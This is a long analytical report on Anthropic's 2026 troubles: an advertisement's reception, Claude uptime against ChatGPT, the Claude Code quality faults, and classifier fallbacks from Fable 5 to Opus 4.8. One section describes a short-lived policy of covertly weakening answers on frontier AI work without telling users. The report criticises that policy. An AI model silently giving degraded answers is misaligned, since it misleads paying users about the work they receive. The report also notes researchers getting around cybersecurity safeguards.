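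Those experiments also differ greatly from a television advertisement. Many of them tested health messages that recommended a way for people to protect themselves. They measured whether people moved towards the recommendation, but generally not whether they came to like the sender. A smoker can quit after seeing a horrible advertisement and still resent whoever made it. A health ministry may be satisfied with that result, but for a company trying to build a brand, the resentment could be the advertisement's main effect.

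Research on relief is closer to Roemmele's objection. *Fear-Then-Relief Procedure for Producing Compliance* (1998), by the Polish psychologists Dolinski and Nawrat, describes several experiments, including one in which jaywalkers heard a policeman's whistle and then found that there was no policeman. They were more likely than others to agree to a stranger's request moments later, apparently because sudden relief left them less inclined to think it over. The film does not reproduce these conditions very well, because its viewers learn only that there is hope, not that the danger has gone, and nobody asks them for anything on the spot.

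### Reminders of death

The shot of the war cemetery might also make viewers think about their own deaths. According to terror management theory, people who have just done so defend their beliefs and their group more strongly, because these give them a sense of lasting significance. If this "mortality salience effect" were reliable, the shot might unsettle American viewers and also make them more attached to familiar things, more hostile to outsiders or more receptive to a brand that offers meaning. Critics could then reasonably suspect an advertiser of exploiting the effect.

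*Many Labs 4* (Klein, Cook, Ebersole and colleagues, 2022) tried to reproduce a classic 1994 experiment on the effect. Participants wrote about either their own death or watching television. Later they read one essay that praised the United States and one that criticised it, and rated the author of each. The theory predicts that those who wrote about death will favour the pro-American author more strongly. Some laboratories followed advice from the original researchers and others worked out the procedure themselves, so the team could see whether expert help made a difference.

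Across 17 laboratories and 1,550 participants after exclusions, the team could not reproduce the finding with or without the original researchers' advice. They concluded that the original result was either a false positive or dependent on conditions that nobody fully understands or that no longer exist.

Supporters of the theory disputed this. Responding to an earlier version of the analysis, *A Word of Caution about Many Labs 4* (Chatard, Hirschberger and Pyszczynski, 2020) argued that the team had departed from its registered plan, and that the effect appeared when the plan was followed in laboratories that had used the experts' advice. Haaf and colleagues (2020) then reanalysed the data under many rules for which participants to include, and most of their analyses still gave evidence against the effect. One failed replication does not refute a theory supported by hundreds of studies, but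 it does make the theory a weak basis for any claim about how a film affects people's minds.

The film would be a weak test of the theory anyway, because the participants had to write about their own deaths, while the film's viewers saw other people's graves for about half a second. Viewers who were upset by the shot simply thought it was disrespectful.

### What viewers thought

IBTimes UK reported a "massive backlash" and said the first half of the film left a mark that the second half could not fully erase. There was a backlash on X, but posts and comments cannot establish whether the first half's effect on viewers outlasted the second half.

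Most viewers of most advertisements don't respond publicly, so people who post about one are already unusual. Those who post about Claude are unusual in other ways too. The Wisconsin report found that 84% of the authors whose sex the software could guess were male, and that 66% seemed to be interested in computing. It cautions that its records are posts, not people, and are not a random sample of any group. Сизов also noticed that many of the film's critics seemed to work in technology. One of those he quotes made an insider's complaint, calling Anthropic an amazing company with the worst corporate communications in history.

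The favourable comments have the same weakness. TechRadar noticed that quite a few people under the YouTube video were asking for more access to Claude Fable. They were evidently customers already, or wanted to be, so their comments are weak evidence of how the film came across to a family that saw it during a football match and had never used Claude.

Once Altman had joked about the film, many people would have watched it for the first time having already heard that he thought it was satire. Later reactions are therefore not independent of earlier ones, and many of the mocking posts may not reflect separate judgements.

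Advertising companies measure reactions more reliably by showing a film to a panel chosen to resemble the audience and asking everyone the same questions, including people who would never have commented on their own. iSpot tested "Problems" this way with Americans aged 16 to 49 and found that they responded mainly to how it looked. No comparable score or opinion poll for "There's hope in hard questions" seems to be public, though Anthropic or Mother may well have tested it privately, as large advertisers often do.

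Praise from the advertising trade is not good evidence of how viewers react. remio's *Anthropic Super Bowl Ad Flop*, a post on a software company's blog, reports that iSpot's data put Anthropic's February Super Bowl advertisement in the bottom 3% of Super Bowl commercials from the previous five years. The blog is a secondhand source, and the ranking's meaning depends on which of iSpot's measures it used. But if it is even roughly right, viewers disliked or ignored an advertisement from the same campaign that won the Film Grand Prix at Cannes a few months later. Hall's 8 for the new film may likewise not reflect what viewers think of it.

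Anthropic could produce better evidence. It describes its poll of 52,000 Americans as a first round, and a second may follow. That would show whether the share who trust AI companies with decisions about AI has moved from 15%. But a second round could not separate the film's influence from that of other events between the polls, including the incidents Anthropic disclosed three weeks after the film's release. Measuring the film's effect would require showing it to a random half of a sample and asking both halves how much they trust Anthropic, which would cost little compared with advertising during the World Cup.

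## Whether Claude had become less reliable

The evidence suggests that Claude's uptime improved but the quality of its answers declined. The service was down for about half as many hours in the summer of 2026 as in the spring, but Anthropic's best public model did noticeably worse on a coding test in July than in June.

### How companies calculate uptime

Uptime is the percentage of a period during which a service worked. In a 30-day month, 99% uptime means 7.2 hours of downtime and 99.9% means about 43 minutes, a difference that can matter to someone with a deadline.

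It is hard to decide what counts as downtime. If one Claude model fails on a fifth of requests for an hour while the others work normally, Anthropic has to choose how much of that hour to record as downtime. OpenAI (2026) warns on its status page that its figures combine all subscription tiers, models and types of error, so a customer may have had better or worse service than the average. The Nines, a site that compares the two companies' status pages day by day, treats a day marked "degraded" as having no measured downtime, so a slow or error-prone afternoon may leave the uptime figure unchanged.

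Each company also runs its own page and decides what to put on it. On 14 August, an invalid security certificate stopped people from reaching Claude's page.

### Uptime in spring and summer 2026

The fairest comparison is in *ChatGPT and Claude downtime*, an article on the technology site Notebookcheck that gives both companies' published figures as of 4 September. Both sets of figures cover the same 90 days from early June, including the week of Altman's joke. The API rows are for the connection that other firms' software uses to reach the models.

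| Service | Published uptime | Approximate hours down in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 99.64% | 7.8 |
| claude.ai | 99.4% | 13.0 |
| OpenAI's APIs | 99.94% | 1.3 |
| Claude API | 99.5% | 10.8 |
| Codex | 100% | 0 |
| Claude Code | 99.44% | 12.1 |

OpenAI did better on all three kinds of product. Codex's 100% score is hard to take literally, because on 3 September, the day before Notebookcheck read the page, OpenAI logged about two hours of elevated errors affecting four parts of Codex. The score stayed at 100%, presumably because OpenAI classed the fault as degraded service.

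The trend goes against Altman's claim that Claude had become less reliable. On 10 June, Anthropic (2026) reported that claude.ai's uptime over the previous 90 days was 98.82%, or about 25 hours of downtime. That period ends almost exactly where Notebookcheck's begins, so claude.ai's downtime roughly halved between spring and summer. Uptime had been slightly lower in mid-April, at 98.73% according to Remote OpenClaw's *Is Claude down?* (2026), and AIgazine gives 98.96% for early March.

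Unlike claude.ai, ChatGPT had become less reliable. OpenAI reported 99.91% uptime for December 2025 to March 2026, so the share of time that ChatGPT was down had quadrupled by the summer. Its downtime had been less than a tenth of claude.ai's in the winter, and was more than half by September. ChatGPT was still the more reliable service.

Anthropic's uptime percentages evidently exclude the period when Fable 5 was unavailable after the government's order of 12 June. The model returned on 1 July, according to *Opus 5 Does Fable 5's Job for Half the Price* (2026). If Anthropic had counted those 19 days as an outage, claude.ai's uptime for the summer would have been below 80%.

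A 90-day average could also hide a few bad weeks around Altman's post. Pingoru (2026), a site that tracks status pages, gives monthly figures for Claude.ai, and its *OpenAI Outage History* (2026) gives them for OpenAI. Pingoru counts every hour in which a company had any incident open, however minor.

| Month in 2026 | Claude.ai, hours with an open incident | OpenAI, hours with an open incident |
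|---|---|---|
| April | 40 (6%) | 79 (11%) |
| May | 52 (7%) | 134 (18%) |
| June | 365 (51%) | 358 (50%) |
| July | 63 (8%) | 433 (58%) |
| August | 30 (4%) | 64 (9%) |

July was not an unusual month for Claude.ai on this measure. OpenAI's figures are far worse, but the comparison is unfair because they cover all of the company's services, while the other column covers only Claude.ai. Long-running minor faults also dominate such counts. Anthropic (2026) logged a 66-hour fault in November that kept some people, mostly with new accounts, from signing in to Claude's iPhone app through Apple. Most existing customers would not have noticed. The 365 hours in June probably include a similar fault, since they greatly exceed the downtime that Anthropic published for the whole summer.

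Pulsetic's *ChatGPT vs. Claude* uses a similar definition and also puts Claude ahead. Over an undated 90-day period, Claude had no open incident 79.85% of the time, compared with 73.41% for ChatGPT. IsDown's *OpenAI ChatGPT vs Claude* cautions that a company may list more incidents because it is more open about them. Which company looks more reliable depends on the definition, but hours of actual downtime seem closer to what most customers care about, and OpenAI had fewer of them.

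### The main outages

Anthropic logged 27 incidents affecting Claude in the two weeks from 27 May to 9 June, including five on 1 June. Many lasted less than an hour and involved a single model. The longest, on 2 June, took 5 hours and 45 minutes to resolve. On 5 June, errors affected five models at once. Opus 4.6 recovered in 17 minutes, but Opus 4.5 took 2 hours and 21 minutes.

OpenAI's main spring outage came on 20 April. Users could not load ChatGPT, Codex or its developer platform for 4.3 hours, according to IsDown's *Users unable to load ChatGPT, Codex and API Platform* (2026), which labels the incident "minor". OpenAI's *Elevated errors when creating sites in ChatGPT* (2026) covers an 80-minute fault on the day Altman posted his joke, and IsDown's *Elevated errors affecting ChatGPT* (2026) describes about 45 minutes of login problems and errors the next day. A longer outage on 25 July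 affected nearly all of ChatGPT's features for about 1.8 hours, according to IsDown's *Elevated error rates* (2026).

On 17 July, four days after the satire post, Claude users could not select Fable 5 for 30 minutes, about 0.02% of a 90-day period. The interruption worried people more than its length would suggest because Anthropic had been planning to remove the model from its subscriptions. Willison (2026) reported the next day in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent* that Anthropic would instead keep it in the more expensive plans.

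Claude and ChatGPT both continued to fail occasionally. Anthropic (2026) logged 15 incidents between 12 and 26 August, about half the rate of early June, though one lasted more than four hours. Both services went down on the afternoon of 3 September, and neither company gave a cause. On 13 November, errors affected claude.ai, the API and Claude Code for about two and a half hours. On 25 November, ChatGPT had conversation errors for 4 hours and 24 minutes, according to Pulsetic (2026).

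### How answers can get worse while the model stays the same

Training an AI model sets its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. Anthropic has emphasised that it does not change a model's weights after release without also changing the version number. The same model can still perform differently over time because a good deal of software sits between the weights and the customer, although some customers take Anthropic's statement to mean that its performance cannot change.

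To write an answer, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Serving software running on many machines then picks one of the more likely tokens, adds it to the text, and the process repeats. A bug in that software can make it pick a bad token even when the model's weights are intact, and one bad token can lead to errors in the rest of the answer.

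Claude's answers also depend on settings that Anthropic can change overnight. Recent Claude models reason before they answer, and an "effort" setting controls how much. Less reasoning makes answers faster and cheaper but generally worse. Anthropic gives the model a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that customers don't normally see, and the application controls how much of an earlier conversation the model receives.

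### The faults of August 2025

One such fault began at 17:30 UTC on 25 August 2025. For the next 56.5 hours, Claude Opus 4.1 gave worse answers to some requests because Anthropic had installed a faulty update to its serving software. *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* (Willison, 2025) quotes the company's notice, which lists lower intelligence, malformed responses and trouble using tools in Claude Code. Anthropic withdrew the update and then found that the older Opus 4 had the same problem. Uptime figures would not have shown the fault, because both models kept answering.

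In September, Anthropic published a longer engineering report, summarised by InfoQ (2025), that describes three overlapping bugs. The first sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for much longer inputs. It affected about 0.8% of requests when it began on 5 August, and a change in how Anthropic distributed traffic raised the share to 16% in the worst hour of 31 August. The second, a misconfiguration of servers that use Google's TPU chips, corrupted some of the text that Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 produced from 25 to 28 August, and that Sonnet 4 produced until 2 September. The third was a hidden bug in the compiler, the program that translates code for those chips. It disrupted the step that selects the most likely tokens, and affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

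Many users suspected that Anthropic had deliberately weakened Claude to save computing power. In a passage Willison quoted, the company replied that it never reduces quality "due to demand, time of day, or server load". Outsiders can't check this directly, but the details fit an accident better than a plan, since sending ordinary requests to servers meant for longer ones would be an odd way to save computing power.

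### The complaints of March and April 2026

Stella Laurenzo, the AMD director whose complaint Axios quoted in April, had posted it on GitHub, where programmers share code and report faults. The analysis behind it covered 6,852 Claude Code sessions and 234,760 tool calls, according to VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*. The model makes a tool call each time it uses a tool, for example to read or edit a file.

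According to the analysis summarised in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026), between late February and early March Claude went from reading several files before it changed anything to making edits almost at once. It also made more mistakes, stopped too early and asked for permission it didn't need. The analysis linked these changes to a fall in how deeply Claude was thinking.

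Claude had written the analysis from its own logs. One commenter in *Issue*, a Hacker News discussion of the complaint, found it ironic that Claude had written a report on its own supposed inability to think. Another commenter claimed to have written the report, so Laurenzo may not have worked alone.

Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied in the same discussion that Anthropic had begun hiding the model's reasoning from the screen in February. Saved logs would contain less reasoning even if Claude was thinking as much as before, and a model analysing them could easily mistake this for less thinking. He acknowledged two real changes. Opus 4.6 had been deciding for itself how long to think since 9 February, and Anthropic had lowered its default effort to medium in early March.

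Cherny's point about the logs is a good answer to the claim about thinking. It does much less to explain why Claude was reading fewer files before editing them, because hiding the reasoning should not have changed the record of those actions. A sceptical commenter suggested that Claude may have had a much messier program to work on, because Laurenzo's team reportedly had more than 50 AI agents writing over 100,000 lines of code in a weekend. An analysis of one team's logs can't rule that out.

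### Anthropic's explanation

On 23 April, Anthropic conceded in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* that users had been right about much of this, and it traced the complaints to three changes in the software around the model.

The change in default effort lasted longest, from 4 March to 7 April. Anthropic had found that high effort sometimes made Opus 4.6 think for so long that the screen seemed frozen. In its tests, medium effort was much faster and only slightly less intelligent. Users said the drop in intelligence was larger, and Anthropic now calls the change "the wrong tradeoff".

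On 26 March, Anthropic introduced a bug that made Claude gradually forget why it had made its earlier choices, so it repeated itself and picked strange tools. Engineers had meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour away, but the software deleted it again at every later turn. The bug also made the system reprocess text it would normally have stored, which Anthropic believes is why some customers ran through their usage limits unexpectedly fast. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

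In the last change, on 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Weeks of internal tests had shown no harm. The instruction later lowered scores by 3% on one test in a broader set, and Anthropic removed it on 20 April.

The forgetting bug got past human reviewers, automated reviewers and several kinds of software test. It appeared only in stale sessions, and an unrelated change in how Claude Code displayed reasoning suppressed it in most sessions at Anthropic. When the company later asked its models to review the faulty code, Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 did not.

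These faults affected Claude Code and two related products but not the API. Users also encountered them at different times, which helps explain the "wildly different symptoms" that InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) says they reported. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a research manager at Microsoft, wrote on X in April that Claude Code had been sloppy for two weeks even with effort at maximum. The default effort setting can't have caused this, but the forgetting bug might have.

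Anthropic's explanation has two weaknesses. The company wrote that "we never intentionally degrade our models", which may be true of the weights, but it chose the lower effort setting knowing that answers would be slightly worse. It did tell users about the setting in a pop-up, and it denied that a shortage of computing power was the reason. Also, in Laurenzo's analysis, most of the decline in thinking came before the end of February, before any of the three changes. Cherny's remarks about hidden reasoning and the February update may account for this early decline, but Anthropic's report doesn't discuss it.

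The explanation also came late. According to LeadDev's *How Anthropic's silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026), it came seven weeks after the first change, and until then many users assumed that they were doing something wrong. Fortune (2026) reported that some felt "gaslit" and that several had cancelled their subscriptions.

### Why users' impressions are weak evidence

Willison observed in 2025 that complaints about falling quality often turn out to be unfounded, but accepted in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) that these were "grounded in real problems". The episode is a good reason not to dismiss such complaints, but people make similar complaints when nothing has changed.

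Axios mentions an alternative explanation, that people get used to a tool that seemed magical at first and then notice its mistakes more. People also give a tool harder jobs as they come to trust it. Once they hear rumours of decline, they are more likely to blame the model for a bad answer they would previously have ignored. One Hacker News commenter searched his own messages to Claude and found that he was swearing at it about twice as often as in the preceding weeks. He concluded that either the model had degraded or he had become less patient.

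Satisfied users' reports aren't reliable evidence either. In the same discussion, several heavy users said they had noticed nothing wrong in April, when Anthropic's software was faulty. Some of them broke their work into small steps and had Claude plan each one, which may have protected them from the worst effects.

### Tests that follow a model over time

A better method is to give the model the same tasks repeatedly and count how many it solves. Marginlab, an independent project, started doing this after Anthropic's September 2025 report. It runs Claude Code on 50 programming tasks every day, using the same public version that customers use.

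Random variation makes it hard for such a test to detect small changes. If a model solves a share *p* of *n* tasks, the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a model that solves 54% of 50 tasks, the margin is 13.8 percentage points either way. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* gives the same figure for the change needed for a statistically significant result in one day. It gives 4.8 points for 350 tasks over a week and 2.3 points for 1,400 tasks over four weeks. The tracker's maker told Hacker News readers that the daily results were "not super useful" and that running more tasks was expensive.

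In April, a commenter pointed out that Marginlab's tracker showed no problem with Claude Code. The tracker was probably not sensitive enough to detect the faults Anthropic later admitted. The instruction to be brief lasted four days, enough time for about 200 tasks. That gives a margin of error of roughly 7 points, while the instruction's only measured effect was 3%. The forgetting bug appeared only after an hour of idleness, so a benchmark that runs its tasks without pausing would never trigger it. A tracker like this can catch a large, lasting drop in ordinary coding performance, but a clean result doesn't rule out smaller faults.

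Brown's *I tracked Claude Code and Codex pass-rates for 95 days* did report a drop in about June 2026. Claude Code had solved around 54% of tasks with Opus 4.6 and 65% with Opus 4.7, then fell to about 52%. Brown calls this drop statistically significant, but he describes the 52% both as that day's result and as part of a week's decline. If it came from a single day of 50 tasks, a 13-point fall would be within the noise. Brown also sells a service that lets customers switch between rival models, so he benefits when people worry that one of them is getting worse. His figures suggest that Claude Code improved considerably in the spring before any decline.

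### What changed before Altman's remarks

The best evidence for Altman is a test of Fable 5 itself. Mercor, a company that tests AI models on professional work, ran Fable 5 on its software engineering benchmark, APEX-SWE, when the model came out in June. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) reports that it solved 65.5% of the tasks at the first attempt, with a margin of error of 6.2 points. When Anthropic brought the model back in July, Mercor repeated the test and the score was 54.8%. If the July score has a similar margin of error, chance could plausibly explain a gap of up to about 9 points, but the actual gap is almost 11.

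Mercor attributes the drop to a new cybersecurity classifier, which routes many harmless coding requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. Scores on Mercor's tests of other professional work barely changed. So a programmer who used Fable 5 in June and again in July probably did get worse results, and it seems fair to call that "less reliable" even if the underlying model was as capable as before.

Opus 4.8 had far more business use than Fable 5 that month, but the evidence about its reliability is much thinner. *Claude Opus 4.8がnerfされた可能性の検証v2*, a Japanese developer's post on Zenn, describes spells since mid-June when Opus 4.8 used language clumsily and rushed ahead of its instructions, then returned to normal. The developer found no proof that Anthropic had changed the weights and lists other possible causes, including settings, instructions and fallbacks. These are one user's impressions, and Anthropic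 does not seem to have published an engineering report on the period.

Altman was therefore right if he meant Fable 5's coding in the two weeks before his joke. He would also have been right about Claude Code in March, but Anthropic had fixed its faults by late April. His claim went well beyond the evidence if he meant Claude in general in July, and it was probably wrong if he meant outages.

OpenAI's products were steadier in some respects. ChatGPT had less downtime, and in Brown's figures Codex stayed between 54% and 58% through three successive models. But Fable 5's reduced score in July was still 14 points above the 40.8% that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored on the same benchmark in June. OpenAI's newer GPT-5.6 Sol was too recent for either comparison.

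## When Claude passes a request to a weaker model

In July 2026, a programmer who had picked Fable 5 could easily get an answer from Opus 4.8 instead. Mercor gave this as the reason for Fable 5's lower coding score that month. From the day it released Fable 5, Anthropic said it would tell users about most switches. For one kind of work, though, it at first weakened Fable 5's answers without notifying users, a policy it dropped within about two days.

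### What happens to a flagged request

Anthropic's classifiers check each request to Fable 5 and can interrupt an answer while Fable 5 is writing it. They look for material on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, for work on building the most advanced AI models, and for distillation, which means collecting a model's answers in bulk to train a rival model. If they find none of these, Fable 5 answers as usual.

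What the user sees after a flag depends on how they reach Claude. On the website and in the apps, Opus 4.8 takes over and a notice names the model that handled the request, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports the company's safety tests. Other firms' software, which reaches Claude through the API, gets a refusal with a reason, and no answer unless its developer has arranged for Opus 4.8 to try. Bricken, Murag and Grace's *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (2026), a guide Anthropic published on release day, explains how developers can detect these refusals and set up the fallback.

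Constellation Research, a technology research firm, quoted help text from mid-June in which Anthropic promised customers a notice and a label on the answer showing which model wrote it. By October, Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explained that after a switch, the conversation stays with the older model until the user changes it back. Changing it back may not help, because the flagged request stays in the conversation and can trigger the same classifier again. The classifiers also scan files, search results and anything Claude has remembered, so people can trigger one with text they never typed.

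### The limit that users could not see

When Anthropic announced Fable 5 on 9 June, it described the classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, and promised to tell users whenever Opus 4.8 answered in Fable 5's place. The announcement left out what would happen to requests about building frontier AI models, which Anthropic described in the 319-page system card.

Willison (2026) quoted the passage the next day. Anthropic wrote that for these requests the safeguards would "not be visible to the user" and Fable 5 would not pass them to another model. Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would make it less effective, for example by altering the prompt or adjusting the model's internal workings. An engineer who asked for help with the software that spreads training across many chips could get an ordinary-looking answer from the model they had chosen, with no sign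 that Anthropic had held it back. Unlike a fallback, this measure didn't leave another model's name in a log.

Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes a longer extract, in which Anthropic adds that Claude would "still respond helpfully" to these requests. A deliberately weakened answer probably can't be fully helpful to the person who asked.

Anthropic estimated that the measure would affect about 0.03% of traffic, or roughly three requests in every 10,000, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Because that figure is an average over all users, the share could be much higher for the users who were affected. If every affected request came from users who make 0.3% of all requests, one in ten of their requests would get a weakened answer (0.03 ÷ 0.3). If those users made only 0.1% of all requests, it would be three in ten.

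The actual proportion depends on how heavily the affected organisations use Claude, which Anthropic did not disclose. Companies that train AI models may well use it more than most customers do, which would lower the proportion. If they made 3% of all requests, for instance, one in 100 of their requests would be affected. Even then, engineers working on training software would get most of the weakened answers, while their colleagues in accounts would get almost none.

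### The protests and the reversal

Researchers objected within hours. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, collected some of the angrier reactions for Fortune. Nathan Lambert, who works on openly available models, called it "appalling" to lose access to a leading model in an underhand way. Behnam Neyshabur, who formerly co-led an Anthropic project to build an AI scientist, imagined Claude becoming "a bit dumb" when helping with the AI part of Alzheimer's research. His example probably overstates the measure's scope, since Anthropic aimed it at work like designing AI chips and building the systems that train large models. But if the classifier had mistaken a researcher's project for such work, the researcher would have had no way of knowing.

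Anthropic gave in almost at once. Goldman's 10 June article already includes an apology from a spokesperson, who said the company had "made the wrong tradeoff". Anthropic had used nearly the same words in April about lowering Claude Code's default effort. In a fuller statement that Willison quoted on 11 June, it said that, starting that week, flagged requests about frontier AI development would fall back to Opus 4.8 and users would see this every time it happened. It amended the system card the same day to say it had replaced the hidden version.

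The hidden measure therefore lasted about two days, and on 12 June the government's order made Fable 5 unavailable to everyone. It is unclear how many answers Anthropic weakened during those two days. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* points out that the restriction remained after the apology, because Anthropic had agreed only to make it visible. Willison was glad about the change but thought it would be much better to drop this category of refusals entirely.

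One firm's use of Claude reportedly fell from 95% to 73% in three days. It is unclear which firm this was, or whether the percentages are shares of its staff, requests or spending. One firm's figures can't show how customers in general reacted, and a fall in mid-June could have come from the government's order rather than anger at Anthropic.

### The case for hiding a limit

Anthropic's best argument is that people can probe a safeguard they can see. Somebody who gets a notice can reword the request until the notice stops appearing, so a visible classifier has to cover a wide area around the forbidden subject, which makes it catch more innocent requests. If people can't tell whether a safeguard has acted, they don't know when to reword, and the classifier can be narrower. Anthropic said this was why it chose the hidden version, which let it release Fable 5 quickly with very few mistaken flags.

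The argument is reasonable. For much the same reason, banks don't usually explain which detail made a payment look fraudulent. It also implies, oddly, that the secret limit may have inconvenienced fewer people than the open one that replaced it. The spokesperson who apologised also warned that users might see more false positives while Anthropic refined its classifiers.

But secrecy would have worked least well against the organisations Anthropic was most worried about. In the system card, Anthropic says it does not want to speed up other AI developers who may lack adequate safeguards, although it is uncertain how severe this risk is. A well-staffed AI company could give Fable 5 a set of training problems with known answers and compare its scores with those of other models, which a graduate student probably couldn't afford to do. Anthropic had also published the list of subjects, so anyone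 who read the system card knew when to be suspicious.

### The case against

Goldman sums up the critics' main objection as a basic expectation that a tool should either do what someone asks or tell them that it won't. A refusal wastes a few seconds, but a user who gets a deliberately poor answer may build on it or conclude that a promising method doesn't work. The user also pays for that answer, and Engadget mentions the worry that researchers had spent money on a model that was not doing what they expected.

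Hidden limits also make mistakes hard to correct. Users can't report a mistaken flag they never notice, and Anthropic relies on such reports to improve its classifiers. Nobody outside the company could have checked its claim of "very few false positives", though it may have been accurate.

Other critics doubted Anthropic's motive. Jeremy Howard, who runs the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic still let itself use its best model for frontier research while weakening it for everybody else. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, said the "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that talk of AI safety is an excuse for monopoly. In The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5*, Will Brown of the AI startup Prime Intellect says it felt as though Anthropic trusted nobody else to do AI research. Anthropic's terms already forbade customers to use Claude to build competing models, so the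 policy it defended on safety grounds also served its commercial interest. Anthropic may still be sincere about safety, but this overlap is a good reason not to let it apply such a policy secretly.

The measure probably damaged trust among far more people than it directly affected. Users who had never asked about AI training could no longer be certain that a bad answer from Claude was unintentional. The timing was also poor, because Anthropic had admitted to accidental faults in Claude Code less than two months earlier.

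On balance, the critics had the better case. The probing argument justifies hiding how a classifier works, but it is a much weaker reason to give paying customers bad answers, since Anthropic could have refused the requests or passed them to Opus 4.8 from the start.

### Mistaken flags

Visible fallbacks still annoy people whose work is harmless. At launch, Anthropic reported that its classifiers acted in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but some kinds of work set them off far more often than others.

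*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports independent test results from before the June suspension. Opus 4.8 answered about 8% of the tasks in a general index run by Artificial Analysis and about 35% of those in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks. Vals AI found that Fable 5 refused nearly all questions about biology and cybersecurity.

Vals AI's results also show how much the fallback helps. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the ones Fable 5's safeguards blocked, and 55.56% when Vals AI counted each refusal as a failure. So Opus 4.8 correctly answered more than a third of all the questions. Users with such questions would have been much worse off with a refusal, and many would have lost little by getting Opus 4.8's answer instead of Fable 5's.

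Switching to a weaker model could hurt programmers more. Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of 89 coding tasks, five times on each model. Classifiers interrupted 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts, and Opus 4.8 finished them. Fable 5 scored 84.3%, compared with 88.0% for Mythos 5 and 82.7% for Opus 4.8 alone. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5, so the safeguards seem to have removed about 70% of Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8, although they affected only a fifth of its attempts. The flagged tasks may have been the ones where the newer model helps most. Chance could also explain part of the gap, since each score is based on 445 attempts.

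Many of these flags resulted from a deliberate choice. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its classifiers to stop some requests it knows are probably harmless, because this "safety margin" makes a dangerous request less likely to slip through. Anthropic gave Fable 5 a larger margin than any earlier model. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who had recently joined Anthropic, was enthusiastic about Fable 5 but conceded that its safeguards were "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

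The problem got worse for programmers just before Altman's remarks. Amazon researchers had found a way around the cybersecurity safeguards, and their report led to the government's order. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks this technique in more than 99% of cases, but warned on 30 June that it would also flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic said the technique had revealed no abilities that weaker models lacked, and that Opus 4.8 could find the same software flaws. If so, the new classifier sent programmers to a weaker model more often for very little gain in security. Anthropic probably had little choice, since it developed the classifier with the government while Fable 5 was still banned.

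Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it intentionally launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. In mid-July, someone who asked Fable 5 to explain a blood test would quite likely have received an answer from Opus 4.8 instead. On 7 August, Anthropic announced an update that reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests, mainly by letting through everyday questions about topics such as symptoms and lab results.

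### What was still silent on 13 July

By the day of Altman's satire post, Anthropic's stated policy was to notify users of every fallback in its own products. This policy appears in the amended system card, the June help text and the notice about Fable 5's return. These are Anthropic's own documents, but independent testers also found that Fable 5 fell back in the way the documents describe.

A user could still miss a switch in Claude Code. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the tool recorded fallbacks as a separate event in its log, not in the answer's text, so testers had to search the logs to find out which model had done the work. A programmer watching the screen should have seen a notice, but a company that ran Claude Code unattended and collected only the finished work could easily have credited Fable 5 with something Opus 4.8 wrote.

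The clearest case of a switch without notice was in another company's product, Cursor, a code editor that lets programmers choose among models from several AI companies. A user in the Cursor forum discussion *Is there any indication within Cursor when Fable 5 falls back*, online by late July, suspected that Opus 4.8 was answering some requests but could find no sign of it. The reply, apparently from Cursor's staff, confirmed that the editor had no indicator and kept showing the request as Fable 5. The switch appeared only in the usage and billing breakdown, though customers paid Opus 4.8's rates for the part that Opus 4.8 wrote.

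Cursor's users were being switched to a weaker model without being told. The reply describes the switch as Anthropic's decision, but Cursor was at least partly responsible for the missing notice. According to the system card, a developer using the API has to opt in to automatic fallback, and the response then records that it happened. If Cursor had opted in, it had the information it needed to tell its customers.

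It seems unlikely that Anthropic was still secretly weakening some answers. Critics learned of the original policy only because Anthropic had disclosed it, and a false statement in the amended system card would have been reckless for a company that had just filed to go public. Still, nobody outside the company can rule it out, because such a measure would be designed to be invisible.

The criticism that users were being "silently downgraded" was therefore accurate for a small number of people between 9 and 11 June. If Altman made it around 13 July, it was out of date for Anthropic's own apps, but still fair for people using Fable 5 through Cursor. Programmers had good reason to complain about downgrades that month, but Anthropic was telling them about most of the downgrades.

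### OpenAI's own switching

OpenAI had been moving its users between models for almost a year by then. When it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT began choosing automatically between a faster model and one that reasons for longer. Altman wrote the next day that the switching system had been broken for part of launch day, which had made GPT-5 seem much less intelligent. He promised to make it clearer which model was answering.

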